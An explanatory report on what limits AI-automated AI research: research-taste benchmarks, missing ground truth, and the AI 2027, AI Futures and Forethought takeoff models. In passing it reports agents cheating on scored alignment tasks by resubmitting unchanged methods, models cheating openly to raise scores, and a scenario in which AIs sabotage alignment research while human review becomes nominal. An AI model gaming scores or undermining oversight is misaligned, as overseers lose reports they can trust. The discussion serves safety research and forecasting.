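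Jaffe and Sherburn also had 24 human experts play the Researcher under the same limits, with at least two on each task. The experts first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading up on the field, and they weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline. A Researcher that reaches the baseline's score in half the computing time counts as having twice the taste.

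By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 had 2.3 times the taste of the best experts (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human attempt. The best models' taste has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

A second measure from the same test shows much slower improvement. It ignores computing time and compares only final scores, and by this measure the models' taste has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023. Over a year, the first trend implies a 16-fold gain in taste, with a margin of error from about 5-fold to 130-fold, while the second implies a 1.8-fold gain. The difference may be because models now reach an expert's result very quickly but then struggle to go far beyond it. If so, a multiplier measured at the expert's score overstates how much AI taste will help with harder improvements.

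When Jaffe and Sherburn put their faster trend into the AI Futures Model, the probability of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The starting figure of 51% is higher than 38% because the model's results depend on its settings. They call this substitution naive because it assumes that the test reflects taste in real AI research and that a trend less than a year old will continue. Early results from the test had already persuaded some of the model's forecasters to expect taste to improve faster.

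The test leaves out a large part of taste because a Researcher is always given the problem and never has to decide whether it is worth solving. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks that are easy to verify and give quick feedback, and they note that this may overstate progress. Running one chip for 40 hours is also very different from running a large training experiment, where a bad choice might use up weeks of compute before anyone notices.

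### Why taste is hard to train without ground truth

AI companies improve their models' coding skill partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Automatic tests can supply much of the score for code. Training research taste the same way requires a way to score research decisions, and it is often unclear where those scores would come from.

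Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long it would take to get from AI 2027's superhuman coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher. The coder matches the company's best engineers at every coding task and is much faster and cheaper. To make this estimate, they divided the possibilities into four cases and estimated how long human researchers would need to make the same progress without AI help or more training compute.

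| What separates the coder from the researcher | Probability | Time for people working without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or very little | 15% | None |
| Missing skills, which need new training environments that take no more compute than the coder's did | 25% | 2 years (80% range: 1 to 4) |
| Missing skills, which need environments that take much more compute | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |
| A scientific problem, which needs new methods | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |

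A lack of ground truth could cause problems in every case but the first. In the two middle cases, the company has to build environments that teach research skills. Suggested tasks for the AI include replicating a paper, predicting an experiment's result before it runs, and predicting the breakthroughs of the past six months using only older training data. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected ground truth for such tasks to be very hard to get. If it were so hard to get that no environment could teach the skills, the company would be in the last case and would have to invent a method that doesn't need ground truth.

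Some of these tasks are easier to score than others. Running an experiment shows whether a prediction of its result was right, so a company can generate that kind of ground truth with compute. Predictions of breakthroughs are harder to score because someone has to decide which papers were breakthroughs. The 2025 project *TastyBench* used how quickly papers gathered citations as a proxy for their value. It found that leading models predicted this rate poorly, but suggested that the measure itself might be flawed. Citations also can't show how a neglected idea would have done if people had pursued it. Iyer notes that researchers can't replay the development of a technology inside a training environment.

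A decent reply to all this is that coding has the same problem. No automatic test can fully determine whether code is clean and secure and does what the scientist in charge meant. Whatever methods let companies train AI to write such code might also work for research with a little extra effort. The last case also covers obstacles unrelated to ground truth, such as an AI needing far more examples than a person to learn, so the 30% is not an estimate of the chance that ground truth blocks progress.

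Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AI to shorten the gap to a median of about 0.3 years, because the superhuman coder would already make software research about five times as fast. This speedup seems to apply least to ground truth. Fast coders can build a hundred training environments in a week, but they can't tell which ones reward good research if nobody knows how to recognize it.

### Alignment research with a score

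Some problems in alignment research are easy to score, while nobody knows how to score others. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten easily scored failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and leaking private information. Teams of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train each failure out of a small open model.

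An agent proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. The agents shared their results and repeated the process for up to 48 hours. The score was the share of the gap between original and perfect behavior that the method closed, averaged over several benchmarks in a way that penalized neglecting any of them. Methods that damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

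The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their best methods closed 26% of the gap for flattery, 82% for deception and 96% for reward hacking (exploiting the way a task is scored). The improvements held on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had each worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents because the researchers had up to eight hours for an idea but couldn't revise it after seeing how it did, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest.

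A comparison by Chen and colleagues is more informative about taste. They started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. If human judgment about where to start had been scarce, the first group should have done better. An agent costs roughly $4 an hour, against $150 for a researcher, so it may be cheaper to try a hundred mediocre ideas than to find one good one, as long as a benchmark can rank them.

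When agents optimized against only one benchmark, their improvements didn't carry over to other tests. Agents also cheated in 39 of the 1,601 methods they submitted, most often by resubmitting an unchanged method and hoping to score higher by chance. The monitors caught these cases, and none became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

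### Alignment research without a score

Choosing between research proposals has no such benchmark. *TASTE* tests whether AI can do it by comparing models with people. Baig, Joren and Benton had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research, then asked ten safety researchers to rate them. At first, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a second researcher agreed 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

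After the researchers discussed the proposals in pairs, agreement rose to 68%, counting only the judgments they felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. They estimate that an expert would match the recorded preference 77% of the time on the 92 remaining pairs.

The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so even the best model did only slightly better than chance. The other leading models scored as low as 41%, and none did clearly better than guessing.

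These scores may understate what AI can do. The researchers, unlike the models, could discuss each proposal with a colleague and change their minds. When a reader of *TASTE* pointed this out, one of its creators agreed that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and objected that neither side had time for a considered opinion. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%, which is much closer to the human estimate.

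A deeper problem is that the test measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong. Anthropic says human judgment has to serve as ground truth for the hardest tasks, but people's disagreement makes it unclear what that truth should be. Mistakes, such as one researcher misreading the proposal, explained 17% of the disagreements. Another 23% came from different expectations about how the world works, such as whether a technique would generalize, and 21% from different views about how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility. Discussion can fix a misreading, but settling the other two kinds of disagreement would require running the research and seeing what it achieved, and sometimes even that wouldn't be enough.

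The TasteVal and TASTE results are therefore compatible, even though AI beat the experts on the first and lost to them on the second. In TasteVal, the AI saw a score after each experiment and could adjust. In TASTE, it had to judge a plan that nobody had carried out, by standards that experts disagreed about. The tests also differ in subject and format, so the lack of a score in TASTE is only one possible reason for the different results, though probably an important one.

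### Where ground truth binds first

Much of capabilities research, which aims to make models more able, can be scored. For example, researchers can measure whether a new architecture reaches a given accuracy with less compute. If a small test misleads them, a larger run will often reveal the mistake, though it uses more compute. Researchers also face questions without a score, such as which long-term bet to make, but they can make a lot of progress without answering them.

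Alignment researchers need to know whether a model is hiding its intentions, and whether a method that works on today's models will still work on much more capable ones. Tests on today's models can't fully settle either question, and waiting to find out could be catastrophic. So a shortage of ground truth could hold back alignment research while compute or latency still limits capabilities research at the same company.

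The effect could be large. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of capabilities research and 50% of alignment research can be scored, and that AI speeds up only that part. If AI makes it 10 times as fast, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of 5.3 for capabilities research and 1.8 for alignment research. At 100 times, the speedups are 9.2 and 2.0. Under these assumptions, better AI researchers would widen the gap, and moving people and chips to alignment would only partly close it.

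Chen and colleagues have a similar worry about their own method. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test. Some alignment failures may appear only when an AI works on its own for days, so each test would take much longer. Others are too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark for them. Chen and colleagues expect alignment to keep improving, but perhaps more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

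A company can keep doing research without ground truth, so this bottleneck is easy to miss. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research used to argue that each new generation of AI is safe. The paper argues that this could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe even if no agent is trying to deceive them. Bowkis and colleagues expect undetected systematic errors in tasks that are hard to supervise, and they expect these errors to be correlated because the agents share training data and the studies share assumptions and methods.

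Correlated errors can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose five studies all conclude that a model is safe, and each would miss a real problem 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 1 in 3,000. If there is also a 5% chance that all five share a false assumption that hides the problem, the chance is at least 1 in 20. Another hundred studies of the same kind would hardly reduce it. People make correlated errors too, but AI could produce the hundred studies in a day, and readers might mistake the volume for certainty.

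Small experiments already show some of these problems. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three research runs by AI agents at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organization. Each run produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes, written in dense jargon, and researchers who read the logs often got the wrong impression. Models sometimes cheated openly when told to raise a score. At other times the score was a poor measure of the research question, so an agent could improve it without learning anything useful about alignment.

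Two developments could ease this bottleneck. Researchers might turn more of alignment into scored problems, for example by building a tool that converts a few examples of a new failure into a reliable test, as Chen and colleagues suggest. Or the taste that AI learns on scored problems might carry over to problems without scores. The TASTE creator who replied to readers was unsure about this, and thought models would probably be much stronger already if training on one hard-to-check benchmark transferred easily to others. Whether or not taste transfers, AI will probably keep improving at research that already has scores, because companies will build easily scored benchmarks for their own reasons.

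## The order in AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project has twice tried to combine these limits into one numerical forecast. Its scenario AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional leading AI company. In the accompanying takeoff forecast, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how fast such a company would improve its AI once AI could do the coding. They assumed that OpenBrain would have a superhuman coder by March 2027 and that its compute would not increase after that, so all further progress would have to come from software.

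For each milestone after the superhuman coder, AI 2027 starts with a guess of how many years people would need to reach it without AI, then divides by how much AI would speed up the research. It puts this speedup, the AI R&D uplift, at 5 for the superhuman coder, 25 for a Superhuman AI Researcher, 250 for a "superintelligent AI researcher" and 2,000 for superintelligence. The reasoning behind those four numbers implies an order of bottlenecks.

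### Why coding 100 times faster gives only 5

In AI 2027, a superhuman coder works 30 times as fast as OpenBrain's best engineer, and the company can run 30 copies for every human researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that this would make coding about 100 times faster. People would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to run next, and those steps would become the bottleneck.

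If coding took half of the original research time, making it instant would only double the speed of research, by Amdahl's law. Kokotajlo and Lifland got a higher figure by asking what a company could do if writing code took almost no effort. Most of their answers are ways to learn more from the same chips.

| Effect of almost free coding | Estimated speedup |
|---|---|
| The most important project can use all the chips for a while | 1.5–3 |
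| Teams find ways to run smaller experiments | 1.2–2 |
| AI catches bugs before a run, watches it and stops it early | 1.2–2 |
| Each experiment tests more variables or rules out more explanations | 1.1–1.5 |
| Copies of one AI share the same blind spots | 0.8–1 |
| All of these multiplied together | 5.8 (90% range 3.4–10) |

AI 2027 lowered the result to 5 and called it a guess. None of the ranges comes from a measurement. Some of the gains are easy to picture. For example, medium-sized experiments at leading companies often run overnight with nobody watching, so an AI that stopped a failed run at midnight would free the chips until morning.

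Multiplying separate guesses may also produce too high a total. When Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same method for the Superhuman AI Researcher, they got 417, judged this implausible and turned to other methods. They accepted that the result was a reason to think 5 was too high as well. However, the list leaves out some benefits, such as any help the coder gives with choosing experiments.

### From 5 to 25

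A Superhuman AI Researcher also chooses and interprets the experiments. In AI 2027 it must do this 30 times as fast as the best human researcher and in 30 times the numbers, a stricter standard than the group's later definition. To estimate its effect, Kokotajlo and Lifland began with a simpler case in which a digital copy working 30 times as fast replaces each employee.

In one day, such a copy does a month of thinking, but the chips still deliver only one day of computing. For each month of its own time, it has 1/30 of the compute that a person would have had. The question is how much that slows it down. Kokotajlo and Lifland took their guess that a tenth of the compute would slow researchers at leading companies to 0.4 of their normal speed, and extended it to a thirtieth:

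share of full speed = 0.4^(log 30 / log 10)

They give the answer as 22%, and 22% of 30 is about 7. The formula comes to 26%, which would make the speedup nearly 8, but the choice of 0.4 affects the result far more. The speedup would be 14 with 0.6, the median answer in their poll of six safety researchers, and about 3 with 0.2, the lowest answer. A larger Twitter poll, with 185 responses, asked only how much ten times more compute would help, so it couldn't supply this number.

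Three adjustments turn the simple case into a full Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Step | Multiplier | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The same researchers, 30 times as fast, with the same chips | 7 | A poll of six people, adjusted by judgment |
| 30 times as many of them | 3 (1.5–6) | Brainstorming about what extra labor could do |
| Everyone as good as the company's best researcher | 2.5 (1.25–5) | A survey of eight people |
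| Less variety, because the AIs are mostly copies | Roughly 0.25–0.95 | A "wild" guess |
| All steps together | 26 (8–139) | |

Extra researchers help even when compute is scarce, because they can put more thought into each experiment, stop runs at the right moment and pursue work that needs few chips, such as theory. The survey covered eight friends of the forecasters, all current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They estimated how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best employee rather than the median one. Their median answer was a factor of 6.25. Companies already employ some of these top performers, so Kokotajlo and Lifland used the square root, 2.5, as the gain from today's mix.

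As a check, Kokotajlo and Lifland used Forethought's interviews, in which five researchers had considered a similar workforce. The typical answer was that AI progress as a whole would go about 5 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this, because they thought only half of progress came from software, and multiplied by the same 2.5 for skill. That gave a speedup of 24, with a range of 5 to 112.

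They were surprised that 26 and 24 came out so close, and settled on 25. The agreement is weaker than it looks because both estimates include the 2.5 from the same eight people, and only the 26 includes a penalty for lost variety, which would cut the 24 to about 12. The two forecasters also disagreed about the 7. Lifland would have raised it to about 10 because AIs don't sleep, while Kokotajlo kept it at 7.

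### What binds at each milestone

By this point compute has replaced coding as the main limit, and the next two milestones depend on getting around it.

| Milestone | AI R&D uplift | What holds research back | What lets it go faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | Waiting for experiments, and people's time for analysis and planning | Using the chips better |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | 25 | Experiment compute | More thought about each experiment |
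| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | Hardware and latency | Choosing experiments about 10 times as well |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | Hardware and latency, and eventually the limits of taste | Choosing experiments about 8 times better still |

Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote that without better experiment selection, research would hit sharply diminishing returns because of hardware and latency limits. An AI that can learn from one experiment what others learn from ten needs a tenth of the chips, and waits a tenth as long if the ten would have had to run in sequence. In their view, choosing experiments that are N times as valuable makes progress N times as fast, whatever happens to the rest of the process.

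How far this can go depends on how much room taste has to improve. When the survey asked about taste alone, without engineering skill, the median gap between a company's typical and best researchers was 3.25 times. The superintelligent AI researcher is two such gaps above the best person, and 3.25 squared is about 10, which gives the step from 25 to 250. If the true gap were 2, the step would be from 25 to 100. For AI at the limits of intelligence, AI 2027 expects selection alone to be worth at least 1,000 times as much as the best person's, mainly because it sees no sign of gains leveling off near the top of the human range. One of Forethought's interviewees expected the gains to reach a ceiling.

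Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that smarter researchers use compute more efficiently, and that about half of AI scaling since 2020 came from better algorithms. This shows that research can get more out of the same compute, but it's weak evidence about what happens when the supply of chips stops growing.

The forecast's speed depends on these large multipliers. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that people alone would need a median of 19 years to get from the Superhuman AI Researcher to the superintelligent one (80% range 2.3 to 380), and another 95 years to reach superintelligence (2.4 to 1,000,000). With AI doing the research, the medians shrink to about four months and two months. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave a longer combined median of one year for the first step.

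### Where human review went

The takeoff forecast doesn't include human review as a separate limit. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide research into choosing experiments and carrying them out, and they count interpreting results as part of choosing. They warn that the time people spend "thinking and analyzing and planning" might become a bottleneck earlier than they expect, but they don't quantify this. Once AI reaches the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone, it does this work too, and the limit disappears.

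That is a large assumption if the company still wants people to check the work. By Amdahl's law, at an uplift of 25, human checks can take at most 4% of the original research time. At an uplift of 2,000, people could spend at most one hour checking what would once have been a full working year of research. Better-chosen experiments would loosen these limits, because each advance would need less checking.

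In the scenario, oversight is a decision about safety. On the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that after signs that the AIs are sabotaging alignment research, a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. If it votes to continue, people may still formally approve what the AIs do, but they have little real power. In that case, OpenBrain avoids a review bottleneck by not insisting on review, as real companies can also do.

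### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its AI 2027 forecasts with a single three-stage model that covers the period from the present to superintelligence.

The **automating coding** stage lasts until AI reaches the Automated Coder milestone. The forecasters start from METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the coding tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate. They extend the trend, adjusting it for slower growth in compute and staff and for AI's help with research.

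**Automating research taste** runs from there to the Superhuman AI Researcher. How long it takes depends on how much experiment compute limits the gain from automated coding, how good the AI's taste is at the start, and how quickly that taste improves.

**The intelligence explosion** follows, with people no longer needed. Superintelligence arrives within months in some simulations, while in others progress stalls until the company gets more compute.

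Kwa's summary in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forum copy of the announcement, sets out how the inputs combine:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Experiment throughput depends on coding labor and experiment compute through the constant-elasticity formula, with a default σ of about 0.87, near the lower end of the range Davidson considers likely. Each input also has its own diminishing returns. By default, 100 times as many coders count as 10 times as much labor, and 100 times as many chips count as about 20 times as much compute.

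Faster coding can therefore speed up research only so much. On AXRP, Lifland recalled an estimate that unlimited coding labor, with today's research taste and compute, would speed up research roughly 15 times. The forecasters were very unsure about this number, with a 90% range of 2 to 201. Compute would become the bottleneck almost as soon as AI took over the coding if the true figure were 2, but would hardly matter during the first stage if it were 201.

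The model multiplies throughput by taste, so doubling taste always doubles research effort, while doubling the chips multiplies it by at most 1.57. The forecasters reason that better choices make every experiment more valuable. This is plausible, but the model can't test the idea because it's built into the equation. The equation therefore makes taste the main way around a shortage of compute.

Adding experiment compute to the model was one of several changes that pushed back the forecast for the superhuman coder. With Lifland's median settings, the forecast moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one.

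| Change from the AI 2027 model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| Experiment compute as an input to software research | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in compute and human staff | 1 year |
| Updated settings, mostly for the time horizon trend | 1 year |

The takeoff forecast of April 2025 had already allowed for scarce compute in its multipliers, but the group's separate forecast of when AI would automate coding treated software progress as depending only on labor.

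The two-year delay came partly from correcting a mistake. In the old model, an AI that doubled the speed of research would permanently double the pace of software progress, as if ideas never became harder to find. On AXRP, Lifland gave the extreme example of an AI with an uplift of a million, which would transform research today but make very little progress if algorithms were already close to their limits.

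### What the model leaves out

The AI Futures Model has no separate term for data. The forecasters assumed that data improves in step with algorithms, though it could hold research back more than this assumption implies. Lifland thought that modeling data separately would probably make the forecast slightly later. Partly for this reason, and partly to allow for unknown mistakes, he put his own median for the Automated Coder at mid-2032, rather than the model's late 2030.

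The model also leaves out a likely response to the compute bottleneck. A company with vast amounts of AI labor could shift to research that needs less compute, such as building better software around existing models. Lifland expected this, together with AI's help in designing and making chips, to speed up the later stages, so he put the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of the Automated Coder at 60%, up from the model's 43%.

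In the model, a company divides its chips in fixed proportions between training, experiments and running AI coders. In the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kwa asked why the company wouldn't choose the best split. One of the model's builders replied that they had expected this to matter less than other things, and that "best" was hard to define. A company that wanted the strongest possible model by December would use all its chips for experiments and then switch them all to training, which no real company does. The fixed split probably makes compute the bottleneck too early, since a real company short of experiment compute could move some chips from other uses.

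The model also left out latency and human review, though the group has since added the time it takes to train a new AI model. In the comments, the same builder said that a more detailed account of how people delegate to coding agents and review their work would be more accurate, but that the team hadn't worked one out in time. Coding, compute and taste come in that order partly because the model has no other candidates, so it can't represent a company that runs short of reviewers in 2027.

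### Criticisms and replies

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* lists work that the forecast passes over, including collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety, some of which will be harder to automate than the rest. Lifland replied in the comments that the milestones cover everything researchers and engineers now do to improve AI's research abilities, though he would treat data collection separately. He also expected progress to be less uneven, because long coding projects are often as vague and hard to score as research.

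The post's other main objection is that the forecast builds each guess on the previous one, so the final date deserves much less confidence than any single step. Kokotajlo partly accepted a related point, that forecasts of this kind may suffer from the optimism that makes most projects run late. The forecast does not directly correct for this optimism.

Ryan Greenblatt thought the critic was looking at the wrong bottleneck. If someone made a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all thinking 1,000 times as fast, he would expect pure mathematics to advance more than 1,000 times as fast, however many different tasks it involved, because it needs almost no compute. On this view, only compute or some other outside limit could keep fully automated AI research from doing the same. He thought that much better taste and error-free work could make a fixed stock of chips over 100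 times as useful. Even so, he considered AI 2027's multipliers too high and its estimates of how long people would take somewhat too long. These errors partly cancel, so he expected a somewhat slower takeoff than AI 2027's.

Kwa objects to the complexity of the AI Futures Model. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he counts 33 parameters. One of them sets whether each doubling of the time horizon comes more easily than the last, and he finds that changing it can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Lifland accepted on AXRP that such forecasts depend heavily on judgments about parameters like this, and said they would until people agreed on a better trend to extend.

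Kwa's alternative has eight parameters and took about 15 hours to build. It leaves out research taste and assumes AI never automates all of the work. As in Amdahl's law, automating 99% of tasks multiplies effective labor by 100. The median simulation still passes 99% automation in 2032, and most reach 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035. If this is roughly right, AI research could speed up greatly without anyone automating taste separately.

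In Kwa's simulations where automation is nearly complete by about 2030, each coder, human or AI, has much less compute than today. When automation takes until about 2035, compute per coder stays roughly level because the chip supply has had time to grow. The severity of a compute bottleneck therefore depends on how fast labor grows, and a slower takeoff might hardly have one. How much weight the model gives labor relative to compute makes little difference to Kwa's dates, since both grow quickly.

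Kwa also questioned how much coding ability the model requires before the bottleneck moves. The Automated Coder's arrival depends on a required time horizon, which Lifland set at more than a century of human work. In the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kwa called even three years "complete overkill" for making experiments and taste the new bottleneck. Kokotajlo agreed that a century was far too much, which was why he had set his own requirement at three years. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he cut it to one year after seeing Claude Opus 4.6. This change and a faster trend in the time horizon moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group brought its forecasts forward again in November 2026.

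Another commenter raised a more basic objection to how the model treats taste. In the model, an AI's taste improves as its effective training compute grows, but the commenter argued that taste comes from running experiments. Reading every textbook and interviewing every expert would give an AI a head start, they said, but the advantage would fade as the field moved on. If that's right, improving taste to get past the compute bottleneck would still require compute for experiments.

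How much this matters depends on how quickly taste goes out of date and how many experiments an AI needs to renew it. Lifland told AXRP that the rate at which taste improves as AI becomes more capable was the most important number for a fast takeoff, but that nobody had publicly studied it. Jaffe and Sherburn's test has since measured part of it, but on short problems with quick feedback, where renewing taste takes little compute.

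## The order in Forethought's work and in economists' models

The AI Futures Project's forecasts follow a company through automated coding and automated taste to superintelligence. Forethought's main models begin later, when AI can already do every part of AI research. Economists mostly study the earlier period, when people still do some of the tasks. Where a forecast starts largely determines which constraints it can include.

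### Can software progress feed itself?

Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if a company whose AI could do all of its software research never bought another chip. The company could use the chips that trained this AI to run copies of it as researchers. In 2025 the compute that trained a leading model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expected that number to reach many millions within a few years.

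At first, an AI might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. AI labor may therefore be the first thing to run short. Efficiency gains would ease that shortage, and Eth and Davidson guess that software efficiency, which was doubling about every six months, would soon double every month or two.

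Whether progress then keeps speeding up depends on r, the returns to research effort. Forethought gathered estimates of r from several fields, mostly from work by Epoch AI that compared efficiency gains with growth in the number of researchers.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by how little training data it needs | 1.6 |
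| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The last figure, 4, is the crudest. It comes from dividing the typical algorithm's efficiency growth, about 28% a year, by growth in the number of programmers and computer science graduates, about 7% a year.

Eth and Davidson then adjusted the estimates by judgment. The combined gains from better training algorithms, better prompting and faster ways to run a model might double r. New abilities that efficiency figures miss might double it again. This gave a range of about 1 to 4. But all the data came from years when compute was growing quickly, so they cut the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a company with fixed hardware.

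That cut matters more than any row of the table because the range now includes values below 1, at which progress slows down. Eth and Davidson considered an explosion "at least decently likely" but were not confident either way. They pointed out that with an r of 0.7, which is too low for an explosion, software would still improve about 30-fold in the first year if the first doubling took a month.

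Ho and Whitfill make a larger cut for fixed compute, to a third of the original estimate. Applying that cut to Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4 gives 0.3 to 1.3, which is mostly below 1.

### How fast and how large

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) turned this argument into a forecast. They drew three inputs at random from wide ranges and simulated what followed.

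| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| How much faster software improves as soon as AI takes over the research | 2 to 32 times |
| r at that moment | 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2 |
| How far software can still improve before it reaches its limits | 6 to 16 factors of ten |

In their model, r falls as software approaches its limits, so every explosion eventually slows. They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. A year of progress here means the amount that better software and more compute together have recently produced in a year.

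The three-year outcome doesn't require an explosion in the strict sense. If software accounts for half of recent progress, making software improve eight times as fast gives about four years of progress in one year, even with no new chips, as long as the pace holds. A company could reach that point with r somewhat below 1. The ten-year outcome depends much more on r.

### What the starting assumption leaves out

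Forethought's models begin after coding labor, human judgment and human review have stopped being bottlenecks. Four constraints remain. Ideas get harder to find while the AI workforce grows, and r captures the balance between the two. Experiment compute lowers r. Training time adds a delay, which Eth and Davidson expect to postpone an explosion rather than prevent it. Physical limits come last. Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks also has experiment compute becoming a bottleneck late, after AI labor has grown by a factor of very roughly 100,000.

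Eth and Davidson describe people as "completely cut out of the cycle", so either AI systems check each other's work or nobody does. Suppose instead that the company pauses for 30 days after each doubling so that people can examine the new system. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes 30 days, the company completes eight doublings, a 256-fold gain, in 336 days. Without the pauses, it would have reached the limits of software within 102 days. By the eighth doubling, the research takes less than three days and the human review still takes 30, so review takes up most of the time.

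People do have a role in the paper's discussion of policy. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies commit to keeping software progress below some threshold, such as five times its recent pace, unless they have strong safeguards, including outside sign-off on high-stakes decisions. They also imagine that society might keep progress near a steady rate without planning to, by adding barriers when AI seems to move too fast and lifting them when it seems slow, much as governments tightened and eased COVID lockdowns. Human decisions would then be the binding constraint, but the model doesn't include them.

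### Earlier models with tasks left to people

Davidson's earlier Full Takeoff Model starts before full automation. He described it in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In that model, bigger training runs and better algorithms let AI take over tasks one after another, and people move to the tasks that remain. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025), from Epoch AI, applies similar logic to the whole economy and adds decisions about how much to invest in chips.

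Both treat tasks as complements, so the tasks that people still do hold back everything else. Models of this kind set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at about 0.5 to 0.67, and GATE uses 0.61. If AI labor were unlimited and every human researcher moved to the remaining tasks, the fastest possible research, relative to people working alone, would be

ceiling = (share of tasks left to people)^(−1/(1 − σ))

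| Share of tasks left to people | Ceiling if σ = 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.25 | Ceiling if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.5 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 10 | 22 | 366 |
| 1% | 100 | 464 | About 134,000 |

At GATE's value of σ, human work soon limits research very little. Once AI does 90% of the tasks, research can still go hundreds of times faster with people doing the other 10%. But if that 10% were human checks that no amount of other work could replace, σ for them would be close to 0 and research could go at most 10 times faster. Using a single σ for all tasks therefore tends to understate how much human review may limit research. The 0.25 column uses the value that Demirer and colleagues estimated for AI output and human work in software teams.

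### Capability and efficiency

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli objects that most of these models treat researchers as interchangeable units. This implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible and distinguishes two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much useful work AI gets from each unit of compute on those tasks.

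A software intelligence explosion needs AI to improve in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI becomes extremely productive at its own tasks, but the tasks people still do slow down the research. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same amount of AI labor over more and more tasks. The slower of the two improvements sets the pace of progress in the long run.

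To measure capability, Tadepalli combines METR's time horizon with data on how long people take to complete METR's tasks. By this estimate, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. The returns to research, defined much like r, are estimated at 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. An explosion requires both to exceed 1, which happened in 49% of simulations. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, since it depends on input ranges chosen to span the published evidence.

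In this model, then, the supply of AI labor is more likely to be the long-run limit than the work left to people. That conclusion depends heavily on treating a task's length as its difficulty. Deciding whether to trust a surprising result may take a person an hour, and AI may still be worse at it than at a week of coding. METR's tasks also come with a way to score them, unlike much of the judgment in research. If each doubling of the time horizon automated about 25% of the remaining work instead of 60%, the two returns would be equal, and at any lower percentage the work left to people would become the tighter limit.

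Estimates of efficiency progress differ even more. Tadepalli considers four, and dividing each by his figure for growth in research staff gives very different returns.

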